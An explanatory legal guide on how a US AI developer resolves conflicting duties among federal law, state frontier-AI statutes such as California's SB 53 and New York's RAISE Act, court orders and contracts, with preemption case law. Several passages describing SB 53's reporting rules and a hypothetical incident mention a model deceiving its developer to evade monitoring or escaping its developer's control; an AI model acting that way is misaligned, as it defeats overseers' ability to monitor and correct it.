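# How AI Developers Should Act Under Conflicting Legal Obligations

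## What laws and orders bind an AI developer in the United States?

An AI developer is a company that trains and releases AI models. No single regulator in the United States supervises these companies, and no single code lists their duties. Congress, federal agencies, state legislatures, judges and customers can all impose duties on the same company, and foreign governments add more. Usually a company can meet all of them. Occasionally two duties conflict, and the company has to work out which one prevails and how to act until a court decides, which can take months or years. It starts by identifying the source of each duty, because the source largely determines the duty's rank, who can enforce it and the consequences of a breach.

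An imaginary developer in San Francisco has $2 billion in yearly revenue and a language model large enough to fall under California's safety statute. It must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. It also sells the model to a federal agency, under a contract that limits what it may disclose about the agency's use. A judge in a copyright suit has ordered it to keep every chat log that might become evidence. Users are invoking California's privacy law to demand that it delete their personal data, some of which is in those logs. At least two of these duties, keeping the logs and deleting the data, look incompatible.

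### How the duties rank

The United States Constitution is the country's highest law. Under its Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. The Constitution restrains governments far more than companies, so a developer will rarely breach it. A developer is more likely to rely on it in court, by suing the official who enforces a statute and arguing that the statute violates free speech or burdens trade between states. The developer can ask for an injunction, a court order that tells named parties to do something or stop doing it.

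Federal statutes rank below the Constitution. Depending on the statute, the Justice Department, an agency or a private party can enforce it. The consequences range from damages, the usual remedy for a copyright owner, to prison for individuals. Agency regulations rank just below the statutes that authorize them. A regulation has the force of law only if Congress gave the agency power to make it and the agency followed the required procedure. The Commerce Department's export controls, for example, bind companies directly, and a violator faces fines, prosecution and the loss of its right to export. A valid federal regulation overrides any conflicting state law, including a state constitution.

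A state's constitution outranks its statutes. The state attorney general usually enforces the statutes that matter to AI developers, and can often do so against a company based elsewhere if its product operates in the state. The usual sanction is a civil penalty, a fine that requires no criminal conviction.

A court order is harder to place in this hierarchy, because a judge applies law from some higher level to particular parties. For those parties, it is the most pressing duty. It binds them until the judge lifts it, a higher court reverses it, or a court grants a stay (a temporary suspension). The court that issued the order enforces it, generally at the opposing side's request, by holding violators in contempt, which can lead to fines that grow daily and jail for individuals who refuse to obey.

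Contracts rank lowest because they cannot override statutes. Usually only the parties can enforce a contract, by claiming damages or ending it. A federal agency can also bar a contractor it finds irresponsible from new government work.

California has made one exception to this order of precedence. Its safety statute, SB 53, gives way on any point where it "strictly conflicts" with what a frontier developer has agreed in a federal contract, according to the enacted text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The San Francisco company's disclosure limits could therefore prevail over the state statute, but only because the legislature allowed it. The comparable New York and Illinois acts contain no such clause.

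### Orders, letters and threats that are not law

An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal executive branch. Officials who ignore one risk dismissal. A company ordinarily cannot violate one, because the order is not addressed to it, but an order can bind companies through another source of law. Congress has delegated certain powers to the president, such as power over economic sanctions, and an order issued under such a statute can bind private companies. An agency can also write an order's demands into a contract, which then binds the supplier that signs it.

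The order of most concern to AI developers is *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. According to Schmidt's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, it directs the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to identify the onerous ones, and the Federal Trade Commission to issue a statement on when federal rules against deceptive practices displace state AI mandates. The order also tells agencies to consider withholding discretionary funds from states, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*. These instructions go to federal officials, and none cancels a state statute. The law firm Manatt, in *The Coming AI Preemption War*, calls the order "a statement of intent, not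 a statute", and Schmidt and Loeb & Loeb agree that state laws remain enforceable until a legislature repeals them or a court strikes them down.

A policy framework has even less force. A White House recommendation for legislation binds no one until Congress enacts it. An agency letter or policy statement gives the agency's reading of a law, but any penalty has to come from the law itself. A subpoena may also arrive by letter, but a statute authorizes it and a court can enforce it. An official's threat against a company in a speech or post creates no legal duty either. Such statements can still help a company anticipate investigations, lawsuits and contract terms.

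### Federal law on AI safety

As of early December 2026, no federal statute sets general safety duties for AI developers. In March, the law firm Loeb & Loeb counted only one major federal law directly about AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires covered platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice. The removal duty applies to a developer only if it runs a covered platform.

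Broader proposals have not become law. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, allow the federal government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. After the November midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treated a federal standard as a possibility and expected the patchwork of state laws to continue. Older federal statutes on fraud, copyright, exports and much else apply to AI developers as they do to other companies, but none specifies how a developer must test a model for catastrophic risk before release.

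### What the state statutes require

States have passed their own AI laws, and Loeb & Loeb found at least one in each of 44 states. Some cover developers of any size, including the Texas act. According to Schmidt, it prohibits people from intentionally building or using AI for purposes such as unlawful discrimination or child exploitation, and gives a defense to those who follow a recognized risk-management framework. California, New York and Illinois impose the heaviest duties on companies that train the largest models. Colorado's statute covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

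| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2027, unless litigation delays it |
| Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Use in consequential decisions about people |
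| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Set by the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Who sues for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). A developer's obligations under the law depend on its training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is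 a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The large companies must publish a safety framework, or "frontier AI framework", that covers ten topics. These include the capability thresholds the company uses, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models internally. The act prescribes the topics but lets the company set the thresholds. A separate provision makes it a violation for a company to depart from its own framework. If the San Francisco developer writes that outside experts will test every major model before release and then skips a test, the attorney general can sue. The company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

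Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

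A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

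SB 53 also protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior. An employee who sues needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

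The act caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that can incur it, but does not define how to count violations. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up that trains a model above the compute threshold must produce release and incident reports but faces no civil penalty under that section for omitting them. New York and Illinois copied this limit on who can be penalized.

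New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026 signed an amendment that replaced most of its text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California closely on definitions, frameworks and release reports. But it requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If the San Francisco company's staff reach that belief at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company must report to New York by noon on Thursday and to California by March 16. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, including details of ownership, with a new office in its Department of Financial Services,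 and to pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the penalty for a missing one is $1,000 a day. The act has no whistleblower section.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirements for incident reports, whistleblower protection and a yearly disclosure statement take effect on January 1, 2027. The framework and audit requirements follow a year later. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving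 it. Like California and New York, Illinois has an equivalence clause, under which complying with a designated federal rule counts as complying with the state's.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was due to start on June 30, 2026, but the governor signed a replacement on May 14, and the older act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to products that materially influence decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services, regardless of computing power. A developer that sells a résumé-ranking tool to employers in Denver must tell them its intended and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, its limitations and how a human should review its output. It must also notify them of material updates and keep records for at least three years. The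 law does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them.

Colorado's attorney general must normally give a developer notice and 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if the violation can be fixed. This grace period ends in 2030 and does not protect knowing or repeated violators. The Colorado law's start date is less certain than New York's or Illinois's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it.

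## When do two legal duties truly conflict?

A developer whose legal duties seem to conflict can often obey all of them. Two duties truly conflict only when obeying one makes it impossible to obey the other. If a federal duty and a state duty truly conflict, the state duty has no effect. If they only appear to conflict, the developer is legally required to obey both, even if that is expensive.

### The impossibility test

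The usual test for a true conflict comes from the US Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963). Since 1925 California had barred the sale of avocados with less than 8 percent oil by weight, because fruit picked too early shrivels instead of ripening. Federal rules for South Florida, in force since 1954, judged maturity mainly by the earliest date growers could pick each variety, along with sizes and weights. Some Florida avocados met the federal schedule but failed California's oil test, so the growers sued to stop California from applying its law to them.

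The growers lost on this point. The Court held that federal law automatically displaces state law where compliance with both is "a physical impossibility". In the Court's hypothetical, federal orders forbade the marketing of any avocado with more than 7 percent oil while California excluded any with less than 8 percent, so no avocado could satisfy both. The actual federal rule only set the earliest picking date, so growers could leave the fruit on the tree until it had enough oil and then sell it legally under both systems.

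The Court also rejected, as a general principle, the growers' argument that a federal certificate protected their fruit from stricter state rules. By the same reasoning, a future federal approval of an AI model would not by itself excuse the developer from stricter state duties, unless Congress provided otherwise. Evidence also mattered. The growers' only witness did not testify about how California's rule had affected shipments from Florida, and the Court called the record on that subject "sketchy at best". A developer that pleads impossibility will need to show which ways of complying it tried and why each failed.

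A state law that passes the impossibility test can still be invalid for other reasons. The Court ordered a new trial on whether California's rule placed an unreasonable burden on trade between states. Federal law can also preempt a state law on separate grounds, such as obstruction of a federal purpose, even when a company can obey both laws.

### When one law permits what another forbids

The Supreme Court used similar reasoning about foreign law in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen state attorneys general had accused American insurers and London reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, of conspiring to remove certain kinds of coverage, including pollution coverage, from the American market. According to Justice Souter's (1993) majority opinion, the London firms conceded that American antitrust law could reach them but asked the court to decline jurisdiction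 out of comity, the weight a court gives to another government's laws and interests.

The Court refused by five votes to four. British law allowed the reinsurers' conduct but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both countries' laws by not conspiring. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* explains that the majority limited true conflicts to conduct that one country requires and the other prohibits. Similarly, if Texas leaves a type of model unregulated and New York requires a report on it, a developer can obey both states by filing the report.

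The objection to this test is that a government may have good reasons for leaving an activity unrestricted. Britain had a long-standing policy on the London insurance market, and a narrow definition of conflict gives that policy no weight. Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have compared the two countries' interests and dismissed the claims. The law professor Andreas Lowenfeld, who had drafted the balancing test that Scalia applied and had represented some of the defendants, complained that redefining "conflict" could not make the issues go away.

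### Can a company always avoid a conflict by leaving the market?

Almost any company can avoid two conflicting rules by giving up the activity they both regulate, so if stopping counts as obeying both, almost no conflict is real. In the Court's hypothetical about avocados, for example, the growers could have stopped selling in California.

The US Supreme Court addressed this argument in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013). In 2004 a pharmacist gave Karen Bartlett sulindac, a generic painkiller made by Mutual. A rare reaction destroyed the skin or caused open wounds on at least 60 percent of her body, and it left her nearly blind. She sued under New Hampshire law, which makes a manufacturer liable for an unreasonably dangerous design, and a jury awarded her more than $21 million.

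According to the majority, New Hampshire law required Mutual to make sulindac safer, either by redesigning it or by strengthening its warning. Mutual could not redesign the drug because it is a single molecule, and federal law barred makers of generic drugs from changing their labels on their own. The appeals court had upheld the award anyway, reasoning that Mutual could obey both laws by not making sulindac at all.

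The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Alito wrote that a company facing both federal and state duties is "not required to cease acting altogether in order to avoid liability". In every case where the Court had found impossibility, the company could have avoided the conflict by stopping. If the option to stop defeated the claim, impossibility preemption would mean almost nothing.

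In one of two dissents, Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, thought it literally possible for Mutual to comply with both laws, by leaving New Hampshire or by paying damages. He then considered whether forcing that choice on the company obstructed the purpose of the federal law, and concluded that it did not.

Dissenting in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Company, Inc. v. Karen L. Bartlett*, Sotomayor (2013), joined by Justice Ginsburg, argued that the majority had misread New Hampshire law. In her reading, the law required Mutual to compensate people injured by an unreasonably dangerous drug but did not order it to change the drug's label. This liability gave Mutual an incentive to change the label, but the company could instead withdraw the drug or treat the payments as a cost of doing business. In her view, a state may impose that choice unless federal law gives manufacturers a right to sell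 free of liability, and she found no such right in the drug statute. She warned that the majority's reasoning could let manufacturers use any federal requirement of approval before sale as a defense against state injury claims.

The majority answered that a company can also respond to a statute by leaving the market or by breaking the law and paying the fine, yet nobody concludes that statutes impose no duties. This is a good reply to the argument that compliance is possible because a company can choose to pay. It is less persuasive against Sotomayor's narrower point that New Hampshire's law never required a new label.

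The majority's view is the law, and it applies beyond medicine. Ballard Spahr, in *Supreme Court Rejects 'Stop-Selling' Argument in Conflict Preemption Cases*, read the decision as covering any such dispute between state and federal law. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* defends the result on commercial grounds, arguing that companies would otherwise sell federally approved products in some states but not others.

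An AI developer can leave one state's market by blocking its model's users there, just as a drug maker can withdraw a drug from New Hampshire. If Congress forbade developers to give state governments details of their ownership, a large developer could not lawfully file the disclosure statement that New York requires for deployment. The developer would face a true conflict, and New York could not defeat that claim by arguing that the company was free to leave the state.

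*Bartlett* helps a developer much less if it merely dislikes having to file New York's statement. No existing federal law forbids filing one, so the company can obey every law that applies to it by filing. The ruling does not create a right to sell in every state, and the majority expressly denied assuming that such a right exists, even for approved drugs. The ruling also concerns the Supremacy Clause, so it does not settle a conflict between two states, because neither outranks the other.

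A developer may still withhold a model from a state whose rules it finds too burdensome, but doing so may not end its duties there. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no express geographical limit. If the San Francisco company from the earlier example blocked every user in California, it would probably still owe the state its reports. Blocking one state is also impractical for a developer that publishes its model weights, because anyone can copy them.

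### Apparent conflicts and real ones

The most common apparent conflict is between a stricter rule and a looser one. A developer that reports an incident to both New York and California within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. It may have to write its first report before it understands what happened, which makes compliance harder but not impossible. The avocado growers were in the same position, since they could comply by waiting for their fruit to develop more oil.

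A legal duty can also be in tension with a government's policy without conflicting with another law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the New York law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state rules with federal legislation. But the executive order of December 2025 does not forbid developers to report incidents to New York, so a developer that files a report does not breach it. This would change if Congress enacted the administration's preference as a statute, or an agency with the necessary authority adopted it as a regulation.

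A contract raises a different problem, because the company may be unable to both honor it and obey the law. Suppose a developer's contract with a bank forbids the developer to tell outsiders about failures at the bank, and the developer's model then causes an incident there that state law requires the developer to report. The statute outranks the contract, so the developer has to report the incident. The bank might sue, but courts usually decline to enforce a promise to hide something that the law requires a company to disclose. Many confidentiality clauses avoid the conflict by allowing disclosures that the law requires.

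Some duties conflict only for a time, and developers can sometimes avoid the conflict by planning ahead. If a federal rule gave an agency 45 days to review any change to a safety framework before publication, a developer could still meet California's 30-day deadline for publishing the change. The developer decides when to change its framework, so it could send the draft to the agency at least 15 days before adopting it. That solution fails if an outside event starts the clock. If the federal rule also required 45 days of silence about every incident, the developer could not meet California's 15-day deadline for reporting one, and the two duties would conflict until the silence period ended a month later.

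Suppose a state required developers to publish in full every answer a model gave in tests of its knowledge of nuclear weapons. Some of those answers might contain weapons information that federal secrecy law forbids anyone to publish. The developer would then face a true conflict with no time limit, because it could not obey both laws, as in the Court's example of the 7 percent and 8 percent avocados. The federal prohibition would override the state's requirement for the secret material. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by letting a developer redact published documents where national security or another law makes that necessary.

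### Statutes that give way by their own terms

A legislature can prevent a conflict by writing exceptions for other legal duties into a statute. A company can rely on such an exception without first persuading a court that federal law preempts the statute, although it bears the risk of misreading the exception. One such exception largely resolves the San Francisco developer's problem with its chat logs. California's privacy law does not require a business to delete personal data that it needs to keep to comply with a legal obligation, such as the judge's order to preserve the logs.

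SB 53 has three provisions of this sort. The first is an equivalence clause for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that contain, in Morrison Foerster's (2025) summary, "standards or requirements for critical safety incident reporting". The designated rule must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, but it need not require a report to California. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to use the federal rule, meeting that rule counts as meeting the state's. The clause covers only incident reports, so the developer must still publish its safety framework and release reports.

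Another is the exception for federal contracts, which lets an agency and a company set aside part of a state law by private agreement. It applies only where the act "strictly conflicts" with the contract. The act does not define "strictly", but the most natural reading is the impossibility test. A developer would have to show that any report that satisfied the statute would breach the contract, not just that the agency would prefer silence.

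Under the last provision, the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which would be true even without the clause. According to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, the provision also overrides local laws on the regulation of frontier developers after January 1, 2025. San Francisco could not, for example, add its own five-day deadline for reporting catastrophic risks.

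New York's equivalence clause is similar. Davis Polk notes that the new office in the Department of Financial Services may approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting. Under the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a developer is "deemed in compliance" to the extent that it meets the designated federal standard, but it must send the state office copies of the reports that standard requires. New York would therefore receive the reports, while California might not.

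A developer should read such a clause carefully before using it. Federal guidance is normally voluntary, but if a developer chooses to follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's rule, failing to meet that standard violates the New York act and can lead to a state penalty.

Neither equivalence clause has any effect until a state office designates a federal rule, and Congress has not yet created a general federal rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Governor Newsom's signing statement, which presented the act as a model for other states "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". If Congress created a federal reporting system without displacing the state ones, these clauses would let developers avoid filing under several sets of rules. They would not help if a federal law forbade reporting, because a developer uses them by meeting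 a federal reporting standard.

### A reportable incident under a federal contract

In the earlier example, the San Francisco developer had to report an incident to New York by noon on Thursday, March 4, 2027, and to California by March 16. Suppose the incident was a reportable deception by a model working for a federal agency, and the agency's contract forbids the developer to disclose anything about the agency's use of the model without written consent.

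The company should start with the exact wording of both duties. California's report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company may be able to provide all of this without mentioning the agency or its work, in which case the duties don't conflict and it must meet both. It should also ask the agency for consent immediately, since New York's deadline leaves only three days for an answer.

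The company should also check whether the contract requires silence or merely allows it. If the clause only entitles the company to treat some information as confidential, *Hartford Fire* suggests that there is no true conflict, because the company can report without breaching the contract.

Now suppose the contract bars disclosure of anything the company learns while performing it, and the agency refuses consent. Even the shortest report would breach this clause, so the company cannot comply with both duties. Ending the contract would not help, because the incident has already happened and confidentiality duties usually survive termination. Which duty prevails depends on the source of the duty of silence. If a federal statute or valid regulation imposes it, as with classified information, federal law overrides the state's demand. Under *Bartlett*, the state cannot avoid this result by arguing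 that the company should have stayed out of the business.

If only the contract requires silence, the Supremacy Clause gives the company much weaker protection, and the result differs by state. In California, the contract clause in SB 53 excuses the company from reporting whatever the contract strictly forbids it to disclose. The company must still report, by March 16, everything it can without breaching the contract.

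New York's statute has no such exception and remains binding. The company could argue that the state's demand obstructs a federal purpose, but unless a court agreed, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation if it didn't report. If it did report, the agency could claim damages or end the contract. The company would face the same choice in Illinois, whose 72-hour rule will also be in force by then. Its best chance to avoid this conflict was during contract negotiations, when it could have asked the agency for an exception for incident reports that state law requires.

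## When does federal law override a state AI law?

Federal law overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both, and sometimes even when it could. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room to add rules. In obstacle preemption, federal law overrides a state law that defeats the federal law's purpose. Each kind requires a valid federal law. Congress has passed almost no law on AI safety, so much of the argument in 2026 has been about whether federal agencies can override state AI laws on their own.

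### Express preemption

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued its maker, Monsanto, in Missouri because the label had no cancer warning, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million. But the Environmental Protection Agency, which must approve pesticide labels, had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning. Federal pesticide law forbids states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that this clause barred his claim.

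The main question in the case was what counts as a federal requirement. EPA rules require manufacturers to use the approved label, and those that don't risk civil or criminal penalties. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion therefore treated the approval as a federal requirement, and a verdict for a missing warning as an additional state requirement. The Court had treated federal approval of medical devices the same way in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

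Durnell had argued that Missouri demanded nothing new, because the federal statute already prohibits labels that lack a necessary warning. The majority thought this comparison of the two laws was too general, since the EPA had specifically decided whether the label needed a cancer warning. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with Durnell. She relied on a provision under which registering a pesticide is no defense to a charge of selling it with a deficient label. The EPA had once penalized Monsanto because a Roundup label, which the agency had approved in 1999, did not warn that the product could leak. She reasoned that the EPA's approval cannot determine what a label must contain if the label can still face such a charge. The majority answered that the provision covers only the EPA's own enforcement, not state lawsuits.

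After *Durnell*, a company protected by such a clause can rely on an agency's decision about its particular product, as well as on general regulations. The law firm Dechert expects the Court's reasoning to cover other industries with similar statutes, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs, while Wiley's *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) describes the decision as an application of the pesticide statute's own clause. The opinion gives Dechert some support, because the majority listed similar clauses in other statutes and warned that a ruling for Durnell would affect them.

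The decision changes nothing for AI developers yet, because no federal statute preempts state rules on model safety and no agency approves models. The Court also declined to consider implied preemption, which includes field and obstacle preemption. *Durnell* is more useful as a guide to what a future statute could do. If Congress required federal approval of models and added a preemption clause modeled on the pesticide one, a developer could use its approval to resist a state's demand for extra safety warnings. The clause's reach would depend on its wording. The pesticide clause covers only labels and packaging, and the majority noted that a state may still ban a pesticide outright. A clause that covered only safety disclosures might likewise leave a state free to ban a model.

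### Field preemption

In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime for immigrants to violate federal rules on carrying registration papers. The provision copied the federal duty, so anyone could obey both laws by carrying the papers. But Justice Kennedy reasoned that Congress had created a complete system for registering immigrants, including the penalties, so even a matching state rule intruded on it. Otherwise Arizona could prosecute people when federal officials had decided that prosecution would harm federal policy.

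A developer cannot yet make this argument about AI safety, because Congress has not created a system for testing models or reporting incidents. Even a comprehensive federal act might leave states some room to regulate. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Court held that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety. The Court still let California halt new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because the state had acted for economic reasons.

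### Obstacle preemption

Alexis Geier was badly injured in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree in Washington, D.C. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda under local law for failing to install one. A federal standard required carmakers to put airbags or other automatic protection in only some of their 1987 cars. Honda could have obeyed both the federal standard and the duty Geier claimed by putting airbags in every car.

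In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a federal safety standard barred a lawsuit over Honda's failure to install an airbag. Justice Breyer wrote for the majority that the Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a gradual introduction and a mix of devices to lower costs, develop better technology and win public acceptance, and that a local duty to put airbags in every car would have defeated that plan. The statute also provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a company from common-law liability, but the majority held that this clause did not protect lawsuits that obstructed the standard's purpose. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the majority had inferred that purpose from regulatory history and commentary.

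The Court limited this reasoning in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). A later version of the standard let carmakers choose between two types of belt for some rear seats. The justices unanimously allowed a lawsuit over one of the permitted types, because preserving the choice was not a significant federal objective. A state may therefore remove an option that federal law allows, unless preserving that option was a significant federal objective.

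Suppose Congress told an agency to let developers choose between outside audits and continuous government monitoring so the agency could compare the results. The Illinois audit requirement would push every large developer toward audits and could spoil the comparison. A developer could obey both laws by accepting both audits and monitoring, but it would still have a good argument that the Illinois requirement is preempted as an obstacle to Congress's purpose. Without such a program, the developer has no federal purpose to invoke, because the policy in the December 2025 executive order is not law.

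### When can an agency preempt state law?

Congress can preempt state law on any subject within its constitutional powers, but a federal agency can do so only within the authority Congress gave it. The leading case is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered states to use its method of depreciating telephone equipment when they set local phone rates, arguing that the states' own methods frustrated federal policy. But the Communications Act denied the FCC jurisdiction over local service, and the Supreme Court ruled for the states because an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power. An agency therefore cannot adopt a policy outside its authority and then treat state laws as obstacles to that policy.

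Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided how far an agency's authority extends without deferring to the agency's reading of an unclear statute. In a *Durnell* concurrence that no other justice joined, Justice Thomas went further and questioned whether agency actions can preempt state law at all, since the Supremacy Clause refers to "Laws" and only Congress and the president can make those. He accepted that states should probably not compel a company to contradict a binding federal rule.

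### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In the December order, President Trump asked the agency for a statement on state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC issued a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, after its commissioners approved it 2–0, according to the FTC (2026). The public could comment until July 31. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

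The theory assumes that people expect AI systems to give accurate answers. As Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, a company may deceive people if it steers its system toward an undisclosed objective, such as an ideological agenda. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this even to a company that steers its system to obey a state law, and gives Colorado's AI Act as an example. On this view, federal law impliedly preempts a state law that compels such steering.

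Under the proposal, a company may be able to avoid deception by telling users what its system aims for, which is a strong objection to this conclusion. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) adds that the disclosures would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. A developer that can steer its model as a state demands and tell users about it can obey both state and federal law. The two would conflict only if the state prohibited the disclosure, or if no disclosure could prevent the deception.

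Colorado is also an awkward choice. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) noted in July that the state had already repealed its rules against algorithmic discrimination, which were at the center of the proposal. The disclosure and record-keeping duties that replaced them seem unlikely to make an answer less accurate.

Critics also dispute the agency's authority. In March, before the proposal appeared, the technology policy group TechFreedom argued in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) that section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law" and displaces a state law only when the two cannot coexist. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. It adds that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the agency judge which AI answers are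 accurate enough.

The FTC's best reply is that it does not need a preemption clause, because a state cannot require a deceptive act that section 5 already prohibits, and the statement only explains how the agency reads existing law. That reasoning is sound, but a court would still have to agree that the steering was deceptive. The law firm Steptoe notes in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that the agency framed the proposal as guidance rather than a rule. Even a final statement would barely affect California's SB 53, which does not require developers to change a model's answers.

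### The FCC's inquiry

The FCC has two possible routes to preempting state AI laws. The first is Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it preempt state rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications. In November 2025, before the executive order, the FCC asked whether state AI laws might block telecommunications services. The question was part of an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation on provisions concerning preemption*. The second route comes from the December order, which asked the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. FCC chair Brendan Carr promised to start that proceeding a day after President Trump signed the order, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr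 Says* (Roy, 2025). The FCC does not appear to have adopted a standard by early December 2026.

Such a standard would threaten SB 53 more directly than the FTC's statement because, like SB 53, it would regulate what developers disclose. But the FCC would first have to find legal authority for it. Twenty-three attorneys general, including those of Tennessee and Utah, told the agency in December 2025 that its question about AI laws went far beyond its powers, according to the California Attorney General (2025). They argued that none of their laws was "remotely related" to restricting telecommunications networks (Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*). The privacy group EPIC (2026) and its allies also told the FCC that Congress had given it no jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules.

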